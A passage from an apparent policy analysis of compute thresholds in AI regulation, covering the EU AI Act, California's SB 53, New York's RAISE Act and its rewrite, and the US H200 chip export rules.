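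Whether compute counts also depends on who does the training. Suppose the extra 15% went into further training instead of synthetic data. If the original developer did this training, the compute would count, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main run as development of the same model. The developer could not avoid the threshold by calling the result an update.

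By contrast, an independent company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is in the stricter class, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the limit that applies, with a model already in the stricter class, takes on the duties of that class. The 15% added in the example is well short of a third, so by this test nobody would have to notify the Commission of the modified model, although its weights would be the product of 1.035 × 10^25 FLOP. Two more companies could each add 30% in turn, and still nobody would have to notify the Commission.

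The Commission calls the one-third test indicative. The underlying criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification counts. It acknowledges that few modifications now reach a third, but expects more to as companies spend more on them.

### Estimates, and who can check them

Providers may use any estimation method they judge to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 would be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.035 × 10^25, and for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true figure could be over the threshold and still within the margin. A provider whose best estimate is above 10^25 must still notify the Commission, so the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. However, a developer with several defensible estimates has an obvious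 reason to prefer the lowest.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on the number of chips and how long they run. These estimates depend on what percentage of their rated speed the chips achieve. If 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips run for 26.3 days at 40% of their rated speed, they perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 46%, they perform about 1.03 × 10^25. Before training starts, a developer has to forecast this percentage and could honestly choose either figure.

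The Commission asks providers to document their assumptions and can demand to see them. Outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI models, considers even its most reliable compute estimates accurate only within a factor of three, which is too imprecise to settle a dispute over 15%.

Six of the models that Epoch AI lists at or above 10^25 have estimates just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. One is Inflection-2.5, which Inflection said had used 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI estimated 10^25 anyway, because the model did better on tests than an earlier model for which Inflection had reported 10^25.

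### A fixed figure can loosen and tighten at once

Better training methods can quickly loosen a fixed threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. A developer could then reproduce it with less than 4% of the compute that triggers the duties. A little over a year later, it would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the level below which the Commission would not normally regard a model as general-purpose.

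The Commission could still designate such a model. But the developer would have no duty to notify the Commission, which would have to identify the model itself or rely on its scientific panel to do so.

Growing budgets have the opposite effect, since they bring more models over a fixed line. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that are probably below that level but that it could not confidently rule out. The list ends with models from mid-2025 and does not count variants of a model separately, so today's total must be higher.

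A threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, would also come to cover many models. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The pace is very uncertain, as its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80 for 2027. In every scenario, though, regulators must either deal with many more models or raise the threshold.

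The two effects do not cancel out, because they apply to different models. A company with efficient methods can train a model that would have been among the world's best a few years ago and stay below 10^25 operations, while another company can use more than that on a mediocre model and take on all the duties.

### Who has asked for a change

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make this necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

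The Commission would make the change by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the AI Act gives it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have at least three months to object, and either can block it.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher known for warning about the technology's dangers, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it, presumably one easier to use than Article 52. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

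The Commission's research arm then produced six reports on regulating general-purpose models, which covered compute thresholds among other subjects, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that by February 2026 a review of the compute threshold was on an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year. The same list gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. If these are the criteria for designating individual models, that order is worrying, because the Commission needs them to catch efficient models below the threshold and would need them more if it raised the threshold.

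Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although governments and experts had urged it to. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

The EU loosened a different part of the act that summer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends mainly on what a system is used for. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The version of Article 51 on the European Commission's website, which includes the July amendments, still gives 10^25 as the threshold. As of autumn 2026, there was no public sign that the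 Commission had adopted a delegated act to change it.

### Would a higher figure loosen the limit?

Raising the threshold would loosen the rules for some models. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider would probably no longer have the duties that follow from that presumption. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and only two of those estimates are above 10^26. Both of the listed models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, would fall below the new threshold.

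But the act targets the most advanced models of the day, and many of the 33 models no longer fit that description. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was at the frontier when it came out in 2023. Keeping models like it in the class permanently would widen the act's original scope. A higher threshold could therefore keep the scope much as it was, provided that the models it exempted were clearly behind the leading ones.

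It would be easy to raise the threshold too far, however. In 2023 it was a little under half of GPT-4's estimated compute. The same fraction of Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 would be about 2.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4, which came out three months after Grok-3, is 1.5 × 10^26. Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic put under its ASL-3 protections, would have fallen below a threshold that had risen in proportion to the largest training run. The Commission could have designated Opus 4 individually, but a compute threshold is meant to identify such models before anyone has tested them.

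Because the act defines the class by comparison with the best models, a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can eventually leave the class as better models come out, even though it is no less dangerous. The Commission said in 2024 that society may adapt to more advanced models. It probably will adapt to some abilities, for instance if companies fix the software flaws that a model can find, but adapting to others may take many years, and nobody can tell which is which from a compute figure. For anyone who sees the limit as protection against particular abilities, raising it is a loosening unless the Commission also has a working method for designating dangerous models below it.

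If a higher threshold took effect during a training run, the Commission would know which company it was helping. It could avoid this by applying the new threshold only to runs that had not yet started. Even without that precaution, a delegated act would get more scrutiny than a change to the counting guidelines, because it would be public and two other institutions could object to it.

### When a developer changes its own framework

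The threshold determines which providers have the extra duties. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, monitors whether the providers that sign the code follow it.

The code requires a signatory with a model in the stricter class to write a safety and security framework, much like the frontier safety frameworks that several developers already had. Whenever the company updates the framework, it must include a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, with a version number and date. It must give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. The company must also review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework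 has become inadequate.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, before the code existed. If the code had applied and Anthropic had confirmed the change that day, the company would have had to send the AI Office the new text and its reasons for the change by 21 May, one day before it launched Claude Opus 4.

Signatories have to inform the AI Office of a change, but the office does not have to approve it before it takes effect. The Commission can still use its legal powers if it thinks a provider no longer meets the act's requirements. The public may not see the changelog, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework with a justification.

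The AI Office gets the full text of each version, so it can compare them itself instead of relying on the company's account. This is an advantage because Zhu found many material changes missing from developers' own accounts.

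## State laws in California and New York

California and New York regulate AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The number first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies that were training a model above that threshold, or planning to, to report to the federal government on the training, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. It did not limit how large a model they could train. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress because Biden had set the threshold by executive order.

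In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener used the same threshold in SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which still focused on large developers but mainly required them to publish safety information, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 became law that September and took effect in January 2026. New York's legislators had meanwhile passed a stricter bill with the same compute threshold, and their governor asked them to replace it with California's.

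### What New York's legislature passed

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. The act covered any company that had trained at least one "frontier model" and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, whatever its revenue. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own computing cost more than $5 million.

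Those companies could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied before any customer had access to the model.

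Companies also had to write a safety protocol and keep an unredacted copy, with the date of every revision, for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterward. They had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. These records would be useful to an investigator looking for threshold drift.

### The governor's counter-proposal

A governor of New York can reopen a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor sends lawmakers a marked-up copy, known as a redline, and signs the bill if they agree to amend it afterwards. The American Prospect compares this to a line-item veto, though both sides have to accept the changes. Governor Kathy Hochul's redline replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's, almost word for word. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported this first, followed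 by Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Both relied on unnamed people who had seen the redline.

Hochul objected in her signing message that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government did nothing (quoted in Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the change for a similar reason. Its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) calls it a step towards reducing "patchwork policy". NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had instead pressed Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

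The bill's supporters replied that a copy of California's law would add very little, because the large developers already had to obey the original. The main benefit would be letting New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill. Supporters also disliked SB 53's revenue test, which exempts a company from the heaviest duties until its revenue is high, however powerful its models are.

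Both camps had put money into politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. San Francisco Public Press reports that the fund had more than $100 million and also donated to Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. It's hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, but Hochul's redline apparently went further than Tech:NYC had asked. Lapowsky's sources said the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

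### What they agreed

Hochul signed the legislature's version on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the rewritten text. The table compares this text with the June version and with SB 53, the basis for Hochul's first offer.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as rewritten |
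|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $100m in computing costs | Frontier developers with over $500m in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5m in computing costs | Covered only if their own training passes 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
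| Maximum penalty | $10m, then $30m for repeat violations | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | No | No |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the legislators won back more than the 72-hour deadline. New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's asks how they "approach" them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can make rules, which could include requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks. Bores said the outcome proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

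The provisions the sponsors lost matter more for limits on models in development. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue has spent $300 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the June text, it would have needed a safety protocol and dated records, and could not have deployed the model if the risk was unreasonable. Under the rewritten text, it has to publish a short report with the model's release date, intended uses and similar facts, and to report critical incidents. Even these duties have weak legal backing, because the law's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue.

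The deal also narrowed incident reporting, despite the 72-hour deadline. The June version required companies to report the theft of a model's weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law covers such a theft only if it results in death or injury.

Some of the changes made the law stricter. The rewrite counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the June text did not address. It requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks in public. It also removes a cost test that would have loosened automatically as computing got cheaper. At the speed assumed in the European example (an H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed), 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, a model just above the threshold would cost $140 million. At $1.40 an hour, it would cost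 $98 million and would no longer have been a frontier model under the June text.

The provision on distillation was also weaker than its defenders suggested. Lapowsky reports that it was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources complained that removing it "let China off the hook". But a company had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so one that had distilled a single model for $8 million would have been exempt even with the provision.

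### Renegotiation in the open, more or less

The rewritten RAISE Act clearly loosened a limit before anyone had to comply with it, and by most of the criteria that separate revision from drift, the change looks like revision. Both houses of the legislature had to pass it. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the bill on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Anyone could compare the old and new texts. No company's test results prompted the change, and no single model stood to benefit.

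The bargaining was less open. Hochul made her offer days before her deadline, when legislators who refused it risked a veto. Companies had no formal part in the deal but lobbied both sides, while the public relied on leaks for news of the talks. Legislative leaders agreed on the terms before legislators voted in public.

The version that Hochul signed in December was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026, and she signed its replacement on 27 March. New York's ban on unreasonably risky models therefore seems to have been in force, at least on paper, for about a week.

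### What counts towards 10^26 in California

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), available in full in the AGORA archive, uses compute alone to determine which foundation models (those trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) are frontier models. The threshold is more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

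SB 53 applies to developers once they start training a model that they intend to take past the compute threshold. Unlike the EU, California does not require developers to notify it when they pass the threshold. SB 53 also has no detailed rules for counting compute. For example, it does not specify whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts, so a developer near the threshold has to decide for itself, though a court or the attorney general could later disagree.

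The definition of "frontier developer" also leaves a gap when more than one company trains a model. It covers someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 10^25. The total of 1.05 × 10^26 passes the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither passed it alone.

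Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Each must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework (the law's name for a frontier safety framework). The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines its capability thresholds, what protections it applies when a model reaches them, and how it manages risks from using its models internally.

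### Changing a framework under SB 53

A large developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. The law then requires the following steps:

1. The developer decides whether the modification is material. SB 53 does not define the word.
2. If it is, the developer has 30 days to publish the modified framework, together with a justification for the modification.
3. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

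The developer must also review the framework at least once a year. It can modify the framework without outside approval or a waiting period.

Thirty days is long compared with the pace of a model launch. If SB 53 had been in force when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the company could have waited until 13 June, three weeks after customers got Claude Opus 4, to publish and justify the change.

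The law requires the developer to publish the new framework and justify the modification, but not to list each changed commitment or keep the old version online. A company could therefore justify the main purpose of a revision without mentioning a smaller commitment it had dropped, which is the kind of gap Zhu found. Anyone who had saved the previous version could still find the omission by comparing the two.

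### False statements, fines and whistleblowers

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements could do more against drift than the duty to publish. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon.

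A justification for changing a framework is presumably a statement of this kind. If a company wrote that new research had shown its threshold to be too strict, while its internal messages showed that it only wanted to meet a launch date, the attorney general could argue that the justification was misleading. The attorney general would first need to obtain those messages. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption probably protects a company that reads a vague commitment in its own favour, which gives developers some reason to keep their commitments vague.

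California's fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A large developer that publishes no framework, breaks its own framework, makes a misleading statement or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, which earns just over $500 million a year. The EU's limit of 3% would be $15 million for the same company. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law does not let that office block a launch.

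If a developer waives or reinterprets a rule without updating its published framework, employees may be the only people who know. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for informing the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or qualified colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month and, in most cases, report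 to the company's directors every quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protection would have suited the Thiokol engineers, whose objection to launching Challenger never reached the top of NASA. It works less well when a company follows the proper procedure to loosen its framework, because there may be no violation to report and the employee then has to show a specific danger. Staff it doesn't cover have only California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

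### No minimum for a developer's own threshold

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to make voluntary commitments enforceable by a state. The law does this, but developers still choose the commitments. It requires each developer's framework to describe the company's thresholds but does not set a level they must meet.

A developer's framework might call for stronger protections once a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. If its new model seems to do that, the developer could change the threshold to models that can take a novice through the whole process unaided, release the model with its existing protections, and publish the new framework within 30 days, explaining that competitors already offer similar models. If that explanation is true, the developer would probably have complied with SB 53. From then on, the attorney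 general could hold it only to the weaker threshold.

SB 53 may set some outer limit on how lax a company's thresholds can be. It requires thresholds that identify capabilities which could pose a catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that a threshold no dangerous model would ever reach does not count. That argument would work against an absurd framework, but hardly against one that is merely too lax. The law may even encourage lax commitments, because a company now risks a fine for breaking a strict commitment and can avoid that risk by weakening the commitment first.

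The ban in New York's June text would have set a minimum standard of sorts, because a developer that relaxed its own threshold would still have had to show that deploying the model did not create an unreasonable risk. Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit, since the bill did not define "unreasonable" and a company could not have known before a launch how a court would rule. Legislators could have addressed this by naming particular abilities and the protections each one requires. The compromise dropped the ban instead, and New York's final text, like California's, lets developers set their own thresholds.

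SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of an agreement between a federal government body and a frontier developer. Such an agreement could relieve a company of a duty without any change to the law or to the company's framework.

### Reviewing the definitions

California's legislators expected the law's definitions to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, so a higher federal threshold would push its recommendation upwards.

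The department can only recommend changes, and only a new act of the legislature can change the figure of 10^26. This makes the figure harder to loosen than the EU's threshold, but equally hard to tighten, which may become the more urgent need as training methods improve. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

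The review does not cover the thresholds in developers' frameworks. New York's new office must report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The new office in the Department of Financial Services had already opened registration. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers have to register by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect.

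California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and critics have invoked it in a complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders have little official information about how the state uses its powers, because the law exempts incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general must each publish anonymised summaries of the reports they have reviewed.

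## American limits on AI chip exports to China

The compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York trigger obligations, whereas American export rules cap the hardware that Chinese developers can buy. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China AI chips above a certain performance, and until January 2026 the US government normally refused one. Chinese developers could still train a model of any size if they had enough weaker chips, rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. But the cap made large training runs slower and more expensive, and developers had to account for it from the time they planned their purchases.

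In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell China its H200, in exchange for a 25% cut for the US government. The H200's processing performance is more than three times the threshold at which the strictest controls began.

### How the rules measure a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules. It has used four measures of a chip at one time or another:

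- Total processing performance is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.
- Interconnect bandwidth is how much data the chip can exchange each second with devices outside its own package.
- Memory bandwidth is how much data it can exchange each second with its memory.

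Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and total processing performance corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800 in both cases.

Interconnect bandwidth matters for training, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow interconnect leaves them idle. When a finished model runs, the chip repeatedly fetches the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast it can produce an answer.

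### Chips designed to fit

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 on an earlier version of total processing performance and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then released the A800, which had an equally fast processor but a slower interconnect of 400 GB/s, and later made the H800 from its more powerful H100 in much the same way. The H800 had about three times the restricted level of processing performance, yet Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

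The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily, the bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI with military applications. The new rule dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*. It covered both the A800 and the H800, as Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) notes.

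The strictest tier of the 2023 rule covered any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a performance of at least 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92, according to Mondaq. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. For example, a chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the strictest tier. A test of performance alone would not have covered it, even though three such chips have a combined performance of 6,000.

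A lower tier began at a performance of 2,400 for most chips, and at 1,600 for those with a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Its processing performance was about 15% of the H100's, which made it much worse for training. But the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more than the H100, at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. Chinese companies could use the H20 to run models very efficiently.

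Nvidia obeyed the law each time. A seller that knows the rule's exact thresholds can reduce only the chip specifications they cover, which makes the limit less effective even though nobody has changed it. The bureau's best defence was to keep revising the rule, but its first revision took a year.

### The H20: a licence requirement and a revenue share

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia privately that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which the published thresholds for processors did not take into account. Nvidia made the requirement public on 15 April in a filing to investors.

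The government reversed course within about three months. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licences. In August, after press reports, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

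These licences were in effect waivers. The payment, a 15% share of the revenue, probably did not make the sales safer, because it does not change what a Chinese developer can do with the chips.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

Trump first announced the H200 decision on his social network, Truth Social, on 8 December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The legal text followed on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It kept the licence requirement, but for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and less powerful chips, it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

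| | October 2023 rule, strictest tier | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance from which the bureau presumes refusal | 4,800, or 1,600 for dense chips | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth from which it presumes refusal | No limit | 6,500 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | Refusal presumed | Case-by-case review |

The new performance limit is more than four times the old one. The bureau does not explain in the rule how it chose the figure. Based on AMD's published specifications, the MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,900. The bureau seems to have chosen the chips it wanted to allow and set the limit just above them.

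An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter meets a list of conditions:

- Its shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.
- The exports may not delay American orders or use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.
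- The exporter must list remote users based in China and certain other countries.

The bureau also limited the new policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Together with the first condition, this should prevent Nvidia from designing another chip just for China to fit under the new ceiling, because a chip with no American sales would have an export allowance of zero. These conditions don't cover chips too weak to need a licence. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

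The government collects the 25% payment as an import tariff. As Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains, the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so the chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, have to enter the country on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the January export rule. That rule does not include the payment, although Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* lists it among the rule's conditions.

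The detour has a legal advantage, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had confirmed this. *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, in The New Republic, quotes Meeks's account that Trump negotiated the government's cut with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Teter warned Nvidia could not lawfully hand over its profits, and that the administration then came up with the tariff. This account needs some caution, because Teter testified behind closed doors and Meeks opposes the policy. But it fits the order of events, since the payment was announced in December and a legal way to collect it followed in January.

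### Keeping China dependent, or arming a rival

Huang argues that exports keep foreign companies dependent on American technology and fund research, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Supporters of the H200 decision add that the bans gave Chinese chipmakers, above all Huawei, a protected market. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

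Kessler has a point if the aim is to keep China a fixed distance behind, because the best chips improve every year and the H200 was two generations old by late 2026. But as with the EU's threshold, the argument fails if the aim is to prevent China from gaining particular dangerous abilities, because newer chips in America do not make an H200 in China less useful.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so a training run of 10^26 operations again takes about 70 million chip-hours. A company would need about 290 days with 10,000 H200s, or about 39 days with 75,000, the number for which Alibaba got approval.

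The argument that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology has held up poorly in practice, because the Chinese government understood it too. CNA cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that Chinese officials wanted companies to use limited numbers of H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for running their models. Under that policy, China would use American chips for training, where its own are weakest, and still give its chipmakers a large market.

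A separate objection to the payments is that they give the government a reason to approve every sale, when officials should decide licences on whether the buyer and the chip are safe. According to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, Meeks complained in July 2026 that Trump had made export controls a "bargaining chip" in wider negotiations. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which relies on three unnamed people, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Neither report proves that money decided any licence. The bureau rejected or cut many requests, approving about a quarter of the chips that companies applied to sell.

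### Approvals and actual shipments

By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s, MI325Xs and similar chips across 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000. In January 2025, before that approval, the Pentagon had listed Tencent as a company with links to China's military. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the list in June 2026, after the bureau had approved chips for them.

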